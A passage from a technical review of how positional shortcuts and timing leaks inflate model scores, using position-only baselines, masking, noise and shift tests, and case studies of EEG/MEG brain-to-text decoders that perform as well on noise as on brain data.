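| Noise | Random values replace the input, at test time or throughout training | Positions, and the weights if there is no retraining | Whether this model depends on its input, or what a new model can learn without it |
| Swapping | Each example gets another example's input | Trained weights, positions and realistic inputs | Whether the model needs the right input for each example |
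| Shifting | Every position index rises by the same number | Trained weights, inputs and distances | Whether the model depends on absolute position |

### A position-only baseline trained from scratch

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to test any part of an input. The researcher chooses which part to keep, reduces the training and test examples to that part, and trains and tests a baseline model from scratch on the reduced examples. If only position remains, the baseline's loss on new data estimates H(Y|T), the lowest loss that position alone allows. An undertrained baseline gives too high an estimate and makes the main model look better than it is. When every position occurs often in the data, a table of the target frequencies at each position can replace the baseline network.

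Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied monitors that read the record of an AI agent's failed run and name the step at which failure became unavoidable. In their data, a rule that always named the last step, whatever the record contained, was right 67% to 96% of the time. They therefore measured each method's improvement over the best of three rules: always first, always middle or always last. They chose the rule on a random half of the runs and scored it on the other half, averaging over many such splits, so that the choice didn't inflate the rule's score. The methods they tested did no better than the best rule on failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems still clearly beat it on other data.

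The rule's success came from a labelling convention. When an agent gives up without doing anything irreversible, no step makes failure unavoidable, so the convention labels the point where the agent gave up, near the end of the run. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

Comparing accuracies also does not show which examples the model gets right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that the difference in accuracy equals gains minus losses. If a positional rule and a model are each right on 70 of 100 examples, the model may be copying the rule, or it may have gained 20 examples that the rule gets wrong and lost 20 that the rule gets right.

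The word-position baseline of Feghhi and colleagues is a test of this kind. It predicted readers' brain responses about 91% as well as GPT2-XL did. It consists of one number that rises steadily through an eight-word sentence and eight numbers that mark the word's place, smoothed so that neighbouring places have similar values. The baseline also explained why language models with random, untrained weights had predicted brain activity well above chance, a result that had led to speculation that the transformer design itself is brain-like. Adding an untrained GPT2-XL to the position baseline did not significantly improve predictions at any of the 97 electrodes, after correction for multiple tests.

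Researchers need to test the baseline and the model on the same split of the data, and the split can leak information from training into testing. Earlier studies of these datasets had assigned individual moments to training or testing at random, so a test moment often had training moments right beside it. With random splits, a feature that encoded only which moments were close together in time had an R² about 104 times that of GPT2-XL on brain scans of people listening to stories. When Feghhi and colleagues kept each story entirely in training or entirely in testing, GPT2-XL performed at chance.

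A successful baseline shows that the data allow a shortcut, but a model given the full input may not use the shortcut. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that Srikanth and Rudinger proposed testing the full model directly by changing part of its input.

A failed baseline is also inconclusive, because a shortcut may depend on parts of the input that the baseline doesn't see. Feng and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which each example had two sentences with a code word in each. The two words together revealed the label, but neither did so alone, so a model given one sentence could only guess, while a model given both got a perfect score without understanding anything. They found a milder case in a real dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A classifier given only the second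 sentence reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding a single noun from the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although the noun by itself looked useless to a human reader.

A position-only baseline also fails to detect a model that chooses which token to read by its location. In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, the answer is a random token, so position alone doesn't help predict it, but a model can still solve every training example by copying the middle token.

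### Masking, noise and swaps in a trained model

The earlier four-position task with a noisy sensor shows how tests on a trained model can give different results. One model uses only position, while another combines position and sensor optimally. The table gives their losses in nats.

| Sensor input | Model that uses only position | Model that uses both |
|---|---|---|
| Real readings | 0.325 | 0.25 |
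| Masked with a neutral value | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Random readings at test time | 0.325 | 0.42 |
| Readings from the same position in other sequences | 0.325 | 0.41 |
| Random readings, after retraining on them | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Random readings at test time raise the second model's loss by 0.17 nats, although the sensor's information had lowered it by only 0.075. The rest of the increase occurs because the model still relies on readings that no longer carry information. Retraining with random readings removes this excess, because the new model learns to ignore them and its loss settles at the position-only value.

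Retraining on noise discards the model under test, so the last row is the same for both models. This test measures how much a model of that kind can learn without the signal, whereas adding noise only at test time measures whether a particular trained model's outputs depend on its input. A good score after retraining is therefore possible even if the original model used its input, and a large drop at test time does not rule out shortcuts in the data.

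Accuracy would have missed all of this, because it is 90% in every cell of the table.

Noise may also make a large network behave in ways it never does on real data, so a drop in the score is hard to interpret. Any score the model still gets on noise is clearer evidence, because it cannot have come from the signal. The next section covers such results for brain-to-text models.

When a model is retrained on noise, the stage at which noise replaces the input also matters. Giving each input window its own independent noise removes any overlap in content between windows, and so removes the timing leak that the overlap causes. Jayalath and Parker Jones kept the overlap by replacing the whole recording with noise before cutting it into windows.

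Masking avoids false readings only if the placeholder is neutral. A zero is neutral in the four-position model, because the model adds the sensor evidence to the position evidence, and a zero adds nothing. In a deep network, a row of zeros may be as unlike the training inputs as noise is, so a placeholder that appeared in training is safer.

Swapping uses real inputs, so each one looks normal by itself. The choice of which examples to swap determines what the test measures. Swapping inputs between sequences at the same position removes only what is specific to the example and keeps anything typical of that position, such as a slow drift in a recording. Swapping between positions also removes what is typical of the position. A swapped input can happen to carry the right answer, particularly when a few answers are very common, so a model that relies completely on its input may still score above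 chance.

### Position probes in a silent-reading decoder

The silent-reading study by Marquardt and colleagues combines several of these tests. One person read Sherlock Holmes stories on a screen, one word at a time, with 240,141 word presentations in 393 runs of about 600 words. The font, size and colour changed at random so that the decoder could not match a fixed visual pattern.

For each word, a convolutional network turned a half-second of EEG from 19 electrodes into a vector. In half the models, a four-layer transformer with a causal mask and learned position vectors then combined these vectors across the run. Contrastive training matched each result to one of the two kinds of target described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B's word-only embedding or its contextual layer-20 vector.

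The decoder succeeded if the correct word was among its top ten in a pool of 512 presentations from one run. A pool contained about 246 different words, so ten random picks would succeed about 4% of the time. But common words appear many times in a pool and are easier to get right. To set a permutation baseline, the researchers shuffled the model's predictions within the run. The average success rate was 18.3% for the shuffled predictions and 25.0% for the unshuffled ones. The average within-run gain was therefore 6.7 percentage points, and all 576 models had a positive gain.

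Shuffling a model's predictions within a run gives a baseline that controls for word frequency and the run's general topic, but not for position. The shuffle might move a prediction made for the 50th word to the 400th, so a model that predicted from position alone would do worse after the shuffle, and the difference would look like successful decoding.

**The three conditions.** To measure the contribution of position, Marquardt and colleagues ran each trained model with three nested sets of information:

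1. Position only, with a placeholder in place of every word's EEG.
2. Position and the EEG of earlier words, with a placeholder for the current word.
3. Everything.

The placeholder was a learned vector that had replaced words with unusable recordings during training. For the second condition, masking one word at a time would have taken about 600 passes per run, so the researchers masked every 16th word together, which took only 16 passes. This also hid about 6% of the earlier words, which slightly understates the contribution of earlier EEG and overstates that of the current word. It does not affect the position-only result.

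The table gives the average over 144 models for each configuration. Gains are in percentage points, and the three middle columns add up to the within-run gain, apart from rounding.

| Target and architecture | Within-run gain | Position only | Earlier EEG | Current word's EEG | Gain minus position | Spread of masked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only, no transformer | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.000 |
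| Word only, transformer | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.167 |
| With context, no transformer | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.000 |
| With context, transformer | 7.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.091 |

The transformer had processed the placeholder before, but never a run in which every word was masked, so it might have given the same output at every position. Shuffling identical predictions changes nothing, so the position-only gain would then be zero even if the model normally relied on position. The last column rules this out by showing the average cosine distance between the masked outputs and their centre. Without a transformer, this distance has to be zero, because the network processes each word separately and has no position vectors. With a transformer, the outputs varied with position under both kinds of target, so the zero gain for word-only targets means that this variation did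 not help the decoder find the word.

The check rules out only a complete collapse. The masked outputs might still vary less usefully than in normal operation, so the 2.7 points are best read as an estimate.

Position helped only when the model had position vectors and the targets changed systematically with position. A transformer can then learn the typical target for each stage of a run and use it to favour words from that part of the text. Position gives almost no information about a target that depends only on the word, because the embedding of "the" is the same at the 50th word and the 500th.

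Subtracting the gain that comes from position changes the ranking of the models. The transformer with contextual targets had the largest raw within-run gain, but about a third of that gain came from position. After the correction, its gain was 5.1 points, compared with 7.5 for the simplest configuration. In a second set of 192 models, position supplied 2.9 of 10.0 points, and the two configurations were nearly equal after the correction, at 7.2 and 7.4. The researchers count the contribution of earlier EEG as genuine decoding, because the model receives no text and can learn about earlier words only from their recordings.

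Removing the four electrodes at the back of the head gave further evidence that the position-only part does not come from the brain. The average contribution of the current word's EEG fell from 7.9 to 5.0 points, while that of position stayed between 0.7 and 0.8.

Marquardt and colleagues measured how much the decoder gained from recognising the passage by replacing each prediction with one for another word in the same run. In pools that mixed words from different runs, the transformer with contextual targets gained 19.8 points over the shuffled baseline before the swap. After it, 5.9 points remained, so that part of the gain did not require the right word's EEG. For the simplest configuration, the gain fell from 7.9 points to 1.0.

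The size of each part depends on the order of the conditions. Position comes first, so its part includes any information that the EEG could also have supplied. In the four-position task, position accounts for 0.368 nats if it comes first, but only 0.24 if the sensor comes first. Subtracting the position-only gain therefore gives a cautious estimate of the EEG's contribution.

These probes also detect only information that enters through the position vectors, so timing information inside the EEG windows would count as brain signal. The researchers gave all windows the same length so that window length would not reveal word length. But words of ten or more letters stayed on the screen longer, so a window that included the response to the next word could still reveal something about length. The evidence comes from one reader. The researchers also chose when to stop training each model using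 the same validation gain that they report, which makes the absolute scores somewhat optimistic.

### Shifting all the positions

A shift test changes the position indices but not the content. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) added the same number to every index, so that a ten-word sentence might occupy positions 101 to 110 instead of 1 to 10. Because the words, their order and the distances between them stayed the same, a model that used only relative position would give the same answers.

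One test shifted the starting position of the input in four families of language models with absolute position vectors. On a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, the shift made every model except RoBERTa much worse at preferring the grammatical version. GPT-2 had its lowest perplexity with no shift for more than 70% of the sentences. In the OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, shifts usually lowered accuracy on six other tasks, and larger models were no more robust. The effect was inconsistent, however, and for many individual prompts a shifted start gave the best accuracy.

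Part of the loss may come from the artificial gap before the sentence. In training, a word at position 101 normally follows 100 other tokens, but in the test only special tokens come before it. Performance improved markedly when Sinha and colleagues kept the usual first token at the start and put an end-of-sentence token before the shifted text. Performance fell when they fine-tuned models at one shift and tested them at others. Even fine-tuning and testing at the same non-zero shift gave worse results than using no shift, so a mismatch between the fine-tuning and test shifts cannot explain the whole effect.

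Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the test on 33 public models. Shifting every position by 256 lowered the accuracy of the twelve models with absolute encodings by 13 to 52 percentage points. The same shift changed only 40 of 948,000 answers from the 21 models with ALiBi or rotary encoding. Leaving a gap of 64 positions between the start of the prompt and the rest changed answers under all three encodings, and accuracy changed by up to 44 points. Unlike a uniform shift, the gap changes the distances between tokens.

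The rotary result follows from the encoding's formula, so it is not evidence that those models are free of positional shortcuts. Moon and colleagues' "content-free position encoder" used rotary encoding, and a uniform shift should leave its outputs unchanged too, because each token still has the same number of tokens before it.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, explain how that number affects attention. Suppose the score between positions i and j depends only on their distance, as f(i − j). Counting positions from 0, the attention weight under a causal mask is

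a_ij = exp f(i − j) / Σ exp f(d), summed over distances d from 0 to i

The sum has i + 1 terms, so the attention weight depends on absolute position even though the attention score does not. Ruscio and colleagues found traces of absolute position in the attention of three families of rotary models. The first token was a second source of this information, because it can attend only to itself and later tokens can use it as a landmark. The traces were strongest for the first five tokens and small after about 25.

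A shift can also produce false alarms when the model runs at low precision, so the test needs 32-bit numbers. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) reports that shifting the indices changes attention in the rotary model LLaMA-2-7B when it runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Most of the change comes from the first token. In the same format, the ALiBi models that Zhang and colleagues tested lost 28 to 36 points at a shift of 1,024, a loss the researchers attribute to rounding.

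Researchers can test models with relative encodings by placing real tokens before the sequence. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) did this with memorised text and found that models recite a passage much less reliably when its opening words appear deeper in the context. But added text changes content as well as position, so it is worth trying several kinds of irrelevant filler.

A test can detect whether a model reads by location only if it moves the answer relative to the rest of the sequence, as Kawata and colleagues did by using unequal stretches of filler. *Auditing Failure Attribution* applies the same principle to records of agents' failures, moving one cue within a record without changing the error. Any change in the model's answer must therefore come from the cue.

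### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first, and the early results determine which later ones are worth running.

1. Build a position-only baseline before training the main model. If it performs at chance, position-only prediction is unlikely, but reading by location is still possible.
2. Swap the trained model's inputs between sequences at the same position. If the loss does not change, the model is ignoring what is specific to each input.
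3. If the loss rises, mask all the input and then only the current element, to estimate how much of the score comes from position. Check that the masked outputs still vary.
4. Shift the indices if the model has absolute encoding. For any encoding, also add filler or move the answer within the sequence.
5. If the inputs come from a recording cut around events, replace the whole recording with noise, cut it at the same moments and retrain.

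## Brain-to-text models that score well without brain data

Brain-to-text models could eventually help people who have lost the ability to speak. But recordings made outside the skull contain only a weak, blurred signal, so any other information about the words can account for most of a model's score. That information is the timing of the words in one widely used decoder and the preceding text in several other models.

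### A decoder that processes whole sentences

d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, trained decoders on EEG and on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Their data covered 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words. This is the decoder in which Jayalath and Parker Jones later found a timing leak. It takes a three-second window from each word's onset, so it needs to know when each word began. A convolutional network turns this window into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A 16-layer transformer then processes the vectors of all the words in a sentence together, and each can attend to the others in both directions.

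Contrastive training matches each output to the word's embedding in the language model T5. To decode a word, the system picks the candidate whose embedding is most similar to the output. On the dataset with the best results, the right word was among the top ten of 250 candidates 37% of the time, compared with 4% by chance.

Adding the transformer raised accuracy by 50% on average over the convolutional network alone. d'Ascoli and colleagues attributed the gain to the surrounding context in the sentence. They also pointed out that the transformer had no pretraining on text, which rules out existing knowledge of language as an explanation. However, the transformer also let the decoder compare neighbouring windows.

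### How overlapping windows reveal the length of a word

Jayalath and Parker Jones showed that this comparison reveals when each word began. The recordings have 50 samples per second, so a window contains 150. In the earlier example, where the second word begins 0.3 seconds after the first, its window starts 15 samples later and repeats the last 135 samples of the first. In general, for words whose onsets are d samples apart,

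x_i[n + d] = x_{i+1}[n]

where x_i is the window for word i and n counts samples. To recover d, one can slide one window along the other and find the shift ℓ at which they match best:

d = argmin_ℓ Σ_c Σ_n (x_i^c[n + ℓ] − x_{i+1}^c[n])²

The sums run over the sensors c and the samples in the overlap. Preprocessing subtracts a slightly different baseline from each window, so the match is not exact, but the signal keeps its shape. A network can find the time between words without carrying out this search literally, by comparing when a distinctive peak appears in each window. If the peak is at 1.2 seconds in one window and 0.9 seconds in the next, the words began 0.3 seconds apart.

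In the speech data that Jayalath and Parker Jones used, 99.9996% of neighbouring windows overlapped, and neighbours shared 90.6% of their samples on average. This implies that they started about 0.28 seconds apart on average. Across 122,120 pairs, the interval between starts had a correlation of 0.90 with the duration of the first word.

Some words are much more likely than others given the duration. Suppose two words are equally common, with typical intervals of 0.15 and 0.40 seconds, and the logarithm of the interval varies around each with a standard deviation of 0.4. An interval of 0.2 seconds then makes the shorter word about 3.5 times as likely as the longer one. The decoder's targets also contain information about length. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that a linear model could predict a word's number of letters from its T5 embedding with a correlation of 0.71. A network given only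 the duration can therefore move its output towards the right region of the embedding space.

### Five versions of the decoder

To measure the effect, Jayalath and Parker Jones trained versions of the decoder on one person's MEG data from LibriBrain100, a public dataset. This person had listened to about 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences. The researchers put each recording session entirely in the training, validation or test set, and no speech appeared in more than one set.

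They replaced the MEG signal with artificial pulses unrelated to the speech. Plain random noise would also repeat in overlapping windows, but would give the convolutional network few recognisable features to locate. They therefore smoothed the pulses into bumps and generated new ones on every training pass. In one version, they cut all the windows of a sentence from a single artificial signal, at the true word onsets. In another, they generated a separate signal for each window, which removed the overlap. A fifth version received only the interval to the next word.

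The scores are balanced accuracy over the 50 most frequent words. This is the average of the per-word accuracies, so common words count no more than rarer ones, and chance is 2%.

| Version | Input | Words processed together | Timing available | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint MEG | Brain recording | Yes | Yes | 22.3% |
| Isolated MEG | Brain recording | No | No | 9.5% |
| Joint synthetic | One artificial signal per sentence | Yes | Yes | 22.0% |
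| Isolated synthetic | A separate artificial signal per word | Yes | No | 5.8% |
| Timing alone | Interval to the next word | Yes | Yes | 22.9% |

Processing the words together more than doubled accuracy on real recordings, but the decoder did almost as well without any brain data. The version that received only the intervals scored highest.

The isolated synthetic version scored above chance even though its windows contained no information about the words or their timing. Jayalath and Parker Jones do not explain this directly, but for a related experiment they suggest that a joint decoder without overlapping windows can act as an implicit language model and exploit regularities in word order. With artificial signals, the decoder cannot identify neighbouring words, so the most likely remaining cues are a word's place in the sentence and the sentence's length. If so, the extra accuracy comes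 from position-only prediction. A decoder that always predicted the same word would get one of the 50 words right every time and score 2%. A score of 5.8% equals getting 2.9 words right every time, which a decoder might achieve by predicting different words at the beginning, middle and end of a sentence.

The label "isolated" also covers two different designs. The isolated MEG decoder processed each word separately, so it had no access to sentence position. The relevant baseline for its 9.5% is therefore the 2% chance level, not 5.8%.

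### Evidence that the MEG decoder used timing

The synthetic result shows that timing is enough to reach this score, but not that the MEG decoder relied on timing, so Jayalath and Parker Jones examined that decoder's predictions. The decoder was much more accurate on words with consistent durations. The typical durations of its top ten guesses also tended to be close to the duration of the word as spoken, and they matched that duration better than the duration of another occurrence of the same word. Both effects were much weaker in the isolated decoder.

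A further test compared each decoder's probabilities with those of a predictor that used only timing and word frequency. Shuffling the pairing of the two sets of predictions made the match much worse for both joint decoders, but had a much smaller effect for the isolated one. d'Ascoli and colleagues had already noticed that their decoder's wrong answers often had the same number of letters as the right word, which they interpreted as a sign of perceptual features in the brain signal.

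In two of the nine datasets, people read words that appeared at a fixed rate, for example one every 300 milliseconds. The windows overlapped, but the shift between them was constant and so revealed nothing about the word. According to Jayalath and Parker Jones, these were the only two datasets in which decoding words jointly had not improved on decoding them separately. This is strong evidence that the improvement in the other datasets came from the varying shift, because the recordings in these two still contained any real brain activity that extended across neighbouring words.

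The researchers also removed the overlap from real recordings. They kept each sentence's word order but replaced every window with one from another occurrence of the same word, ensuring that no two windows in a sentence shared samples. The original decoder's accuracy fell sharply. Retraining it on such sentences recovered some accuracy, but it still did no better than the isolated decoder. Assembling sentences this way also removes brain activity that continues from one word to the next, so this experiment alone could not show that joint decoding is useless.

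### Other listeners and other tasks

Jayalath and Parker Jones applied the trained decoders to 32 other people in LibriBrain100, and the synthetic version again performed about as well as the MEG version. The MEG version's transfer to new people is informative because d'Ascoli and colleagues had said that their design needed fine-tuning for each new participant, whereas word timing does not depend on the listener. The synthetic and real versions also performed similarly when trained on two other datasets of people listening to stories.

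The leak was much smaller in Brain2Qwerty, a related system that decodes typed characters from windows aligned to keystrokes. Synthetic signals gave 6.8% balanced accuracy on test data, compared with 34.9% for real MEG and 3.45% by chance. The intervals between keystrokes apparently contain little information about which key a person pressed. Overlapping windows therefore create a serious shortcut only if the timing they reveal helps predict the target.

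Many later studies and benchmarks used or extended the original decoder, including earlier work by Jayalath and Parker Jones. D'Ascoli corresponded with them and checked a draft of their paper, but the original team does not appear to have published a reply.

### Decoding each word separately

The remedy is to remove the transformer that connects the words, so that each prediction depends on a single window. Jayalath and Parker Jones kept the convolutional network and replaced the transformer with a small feed-forward network, which reduced the model from about 200 million parameters to 20 million.

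Cutting or masking each window at the start of the next word would still reveal the interval between the words through the length of the signal. If the next word began after 0.3 seconds, the window would contain 0.3 seconds of signal followed by a blank, and even a decoder that processed each word separately could use that length. Fixed windows short enough never to overlap would avoid this, but they would cut off much of the brain's response, which d'Ascoli and colleagues found often peaks within half a second of the word's onset.

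A three-second window also includes responses to several later words, so an isolated decoder might guess a word from what follows it. Jayalath and Parker Jones used a language model to measure how strongly the later words predicted each target. Accuracy on the same set of words was 27.1% where the later words were most informative and 24.0% where they were least, so the effect was small. The decoder might also detect the brain's response to the next word and infer the duration from it, but it would have to extract that timing from brain activity.

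The researchers tested whole sentences on a benchmark of 100 short requests that a patient might make, such as "Can you open the window?" They assembled each sentence from held-out recordings of its individual words, which came from a 92-word vocabulary. This let them average the vectors predicted from up to five recordings of each word. The more closely these predictions agreed, the more weight the system gave to the brain evidence.

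They then combined this evidence with Qwen3-8B, a language model. For a candidate sentence y, the score is

S(y) = Σ A_i(w_i) + λ log p(y)

where A_i(w_i) measures how well word w_i fits the brain data at position i, p(y) is the probability that the language model gives to the sentence, and λ sets the balance between them. A search procedure looks for the sentence with the highest score. The table shows word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the true sentence.

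| System | One recording per word | Five recordings per word |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Joint decoder | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Joint decoder and language model | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| Isolated decoder and language model | 65.6% | 36.6% |

With five recordings, the isolated decoder alone had an error rate of 74.3%, about the same as the language model alone. Combining the two halved the error rate to 36.6%, so they must have supplied different information. Shuffling the brain predictions between words raised it to 88.3%, and replacing the recordings with noise raised it to 97.1%, so the system needs the right recording for each word.

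This comparison puts the joint decoder at a disadvantage, because the assembled sentences have no overlapping windows, so it cannot use the shortcut it learned. But retraining it without overlap barely helped. Its error rate was 79.2% with five recordings and the language model. The joint decoder scores higher only on continuous speech, where the shortcut works.

Averaging can also make a shortcut look like real decoding. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that averaging eight predictions for the same word raised top-ten accuracy to nearly 80% on one dataset, and took this as a sign that noise in the recordings was the main limit on accuracy. Jayalath and Parker Jones point out that averaging would also improve a decoder that relied on timing, by giving a better estimate of the word's typical duration.

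The 36.6% error rate was measured under favourable conditions. The system was given the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence, and one person had heard every word instead of trying to say it. The language model's prompt also described a patient speaking to hospital staff. With a generic prompt, the error rate was 55.2%.

### When the preceding text replaces the signal

A brain-to-text model can also score as well on noise as on brain data because it predicts each word from the text before it. This happens under teacher forcing, where a model that generates sentences word by word receives the correct preceding words as it predicts the next one. Teacher forcing is standard in training, but some researchers also used it in testing, even though a real user's words would be unknown.

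In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues examined an influential model that Wang and Ji proposed in 2022. The model processes EEG recorded while people read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences, then passes the result to BART, a pretrained language model that writes the text. Jo and colleagues trained the model on either real EEG or random numbers, and tested each version on both. The table shows BLEU-1 scores, which mainly measure how many of the output words also appear in the correct sentence.

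| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, while the brain signal made no visible difference. Without teacher forcing, the model often wrote a fluent sentence unrelated to the text. When the text was a review calling a film neither particularly good nor monstrous, the version trained on EEG wrote that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the version trained on noise wrote about a degree from the University of Virginia.

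The pattern was similar with two other language models. After training on EEG, T5 without teacher forcing scored 16.6 on EEG and 15.4 on noise. Jo and colleagues give no error ranges, so this small difference may be due to chance.

Different controls reveal this failure and the timing leak. The decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues, which never receives the preceding text, scores lower when each window contains its own independent noise. The same noise has no effect on a model that relies on the text, but removing the correct preceding words makes that model's score collapse. The model uses the content of the text instead of the content of the signal, so its shortcut is not positional.

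### A model designed to depend on its EEG input

Removing teacher forcing does not ensure that a model uses the brain signal. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models without teacher forcing and replaced the EEG with noise at test time. Wang and Ji's model produced the same sentence for every input. GLIM, a 2025 model designed to work without teacher forcing, produced different output when given noise, but it was still fluent sentences that began with stock phrases such as "He was".

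SEMKEY, a system proposed by Wang and colleagues, works in two stages. First, a network uses the EEG to predict the sentence's topic, sentiment and length, and how surprising its words are. These predictions form a written prompt for a language model, which generates the text in the second stage. Its attention queries come from the prompt and the words written so far, while the keys and values come from the EEG, so everything this attention step retrieves comes from the EEG.

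The next table compares real EEG with noise. Content recall is the share of meaningful words, such as nouns and verbs, that the model recovers. Fréchet distance measures how much the generated sentences as a group differ from real ones, and lower is better.

| Model | Content recall: EEG | Content recall: noise | Fréchet distance: EEG | Fréchet distance: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ji's model | 2.04% | 2.04% | 1.65 | 1.65 |
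| GLIM | 1.24% | 0.56% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| SEMKEY | 2.71% | 0.04% | 0.26 | 1.27 |

SEMKEY produces gibberish when it receives noise, so its output depends on the input. But unfamiliar input alone can make a network fail, so the gibberish does not show that SEMKEY decodes much language. Even with real EEG, it misses more than 97% of the content words.

A better test is whether the generated text resembles the correct sentence more than a randomly chosen one. SEMKEY passed this test 72.3% of the time, compared with 66.8% for GLIM and 50% by chance. But knowing the topic would account for much of SEMKEY's gain over chance. SEMKEY distinguished film reviews from factual texts with 83.5% accuracy. If both topics were equally common and only the topic affected similarity, this accuracy alone would give a score of 0.5 × 83.5% + 0.5 × 50% = 66.8%. The network also receives labels for the reader and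 the dataset, which might reveal part of the topic without the EEG.

Wang and colleagues also showed why BLEU is a poor measure for this task. When they compared each output with a single correct sentence, the model that wrote the same sentence every time got the highest BLEU-1 score, 11.9, compared with 9.0 for SEMKEY and 7.8 for GLIM. A fixed sentence full of common words can share words with many references by chance.

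### A benchmark with repeated sentences

In July 2026, Zhang, Bao and colleagues argued in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* that the data are also to blame. They tested eight models on the reading data Jo and Wang had used and found no statistical difference between EEG and noise. In their view, the models failed partly because EEG changes so much over time, and these data do not include the same person reading the same sentence in several sessions.

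Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, COFETT, contains recordings of two people over eight days. In each trial, the participant read a short Chinese sentence word by word and then silently recalled it. Participants repeated some sentences four times and others 16 times. The researchers trained models to predict the sentence's embedding rather than generate text, and measured the correlation between the predicted and true embeddings. They used different sessions for training and testing.

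On these data, all eight models did better with EEG than with noise. The best, EEGPT, reached a correlation of 0.171, compared with 0.065 for noise. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences and kept the total recording time the same, the EEG score fell to 0.070. The models needed earlier recordings of the same sentences, so their better scores with EEG are weak evidence that they could decode a sentence they had never encountered.

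The researchers also compared the recordings directly. For one person on different days, the average similarity was 18.3% for the same sentence and 17.7% for different sentences. Recordings made close together in time had a similarity of about 21.5%, whichever sentence the person recalled, so the time of recording had a much larger effect than the sentence. If the sentences came in a similar order in each session, a slow drift in the signal could therefore help to identify them. Replacing the EEG with noise would remove both the drift and any language-related activity, so this control could not distinguish between their effects.

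### How a shortcut can absorb the supervision

Teacher forcing can also prevent a model from learning a task it could otherwise learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with the path-star task, in which several paths of equal length lead from one starting point. The model receives the start, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the path to the goal.

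Suppose the connections are 5→8, 8→3, 5→1 and 1→9, the start is 5 and the goal is 9. The answer is 5, 1, 9. Only the choice between 8 and 1 requires the model to work out which path reaches the goal. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct 1 before it has to predict 9, so it can look up the connection that starts with 1. On longer paths, the same lookup gives every later node.

Once the model has learned this rule, those nodes contribute almost nothing to the loss, and only the first choice still trains the model to search. Learning to search from that choice alone is difficult because the model's prediction doesn't improve until it gets several steps right. In the experiments, models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but chose the right path on new graphs only about as often as random guessing would. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first node,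 the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Two changes confirmed the explanation. Writing the path backwards from the goal removed the difficult choice, and even models without pretraining then solved the task. Replacing the preceding answer nodes with placeholders during training removed the easy rule. Most models then failed to fit the training data, but on some of the smaller graphs, models learned the whole task.

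Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that the failure is not inherent in next-token prediction. Small transformers learned the task with ordinary training when he hid or randomly replaced only some of the preceding nodes. If the last visible node is two steps back, the model has to follow two connections instead of one, so it trains on part of the full search. The method worked less well with longer paths or more of them.

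The layout of the input can also create a positional shortcut in this task. Frydenlund noted that if each path's connections stay together in the list, the correct first node is always a fixed distance before the goal. A model can then find that node by counting back from the goal, without following any connections. He therefore interleaved the paths when he wanted to keep each path's connections in order.

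An EEG-to-text model may predict each word so well from the preceding words that the EEG can do little to reduce the loss further. Hiding some of the preceding words during training might make the model rely more on the EEG, but only if the recording contains usable information about the text.

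## Changing or removing positional information

Hiding some of the preceding words during training makes an easy rule less useful. Researchers can treat position similarly by obscuring each token's position, removing the positional encoding, or making the model predict position. They developed most of these methods to help transformers handle longer inputs, so few of the experiments test directly for a positional shortcut.

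The table shows what three of these changes do to the four-token sequence "dog bites man .".

| Scheme | Positions the model receives | What it hides | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nothing | Absolute place, distance and order |
| Common random offset, here 57 | 58, 59, 60, 61 | Absolute place | Distance and order |
| Sorted random positions | 12, 40, 41, 97 | Absolute place and exact distance | Order |
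| No encoding | None | All explicit position | Whatever the causal mask reveals |

### Adding a common offset

*SHAPE* (Kiyono et al., 2021) draws a random whole number between 0 and K for each sequence at every training step and adds it to all the position indices in that sequence. The sinusoidal formula then turns the shifted indices into position vectors as usual. In translation, the source and target sentences get separate offsets. At test time, the offset is zero.

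In the earlier task with four binary labels, position alone removes most of the loss. With offsets from 0 to 500, index 60 is equally likely to belong to any of the four elements, so the index alone doesn't indicate which element it is. Only the three lowest and three highest indices carry any information about this, and just 0.6% of elements have one of them. The offset makes the positional rule harder to learn, but a model can still learn it by comparing indices, since the lowest one always belongs to the first element.

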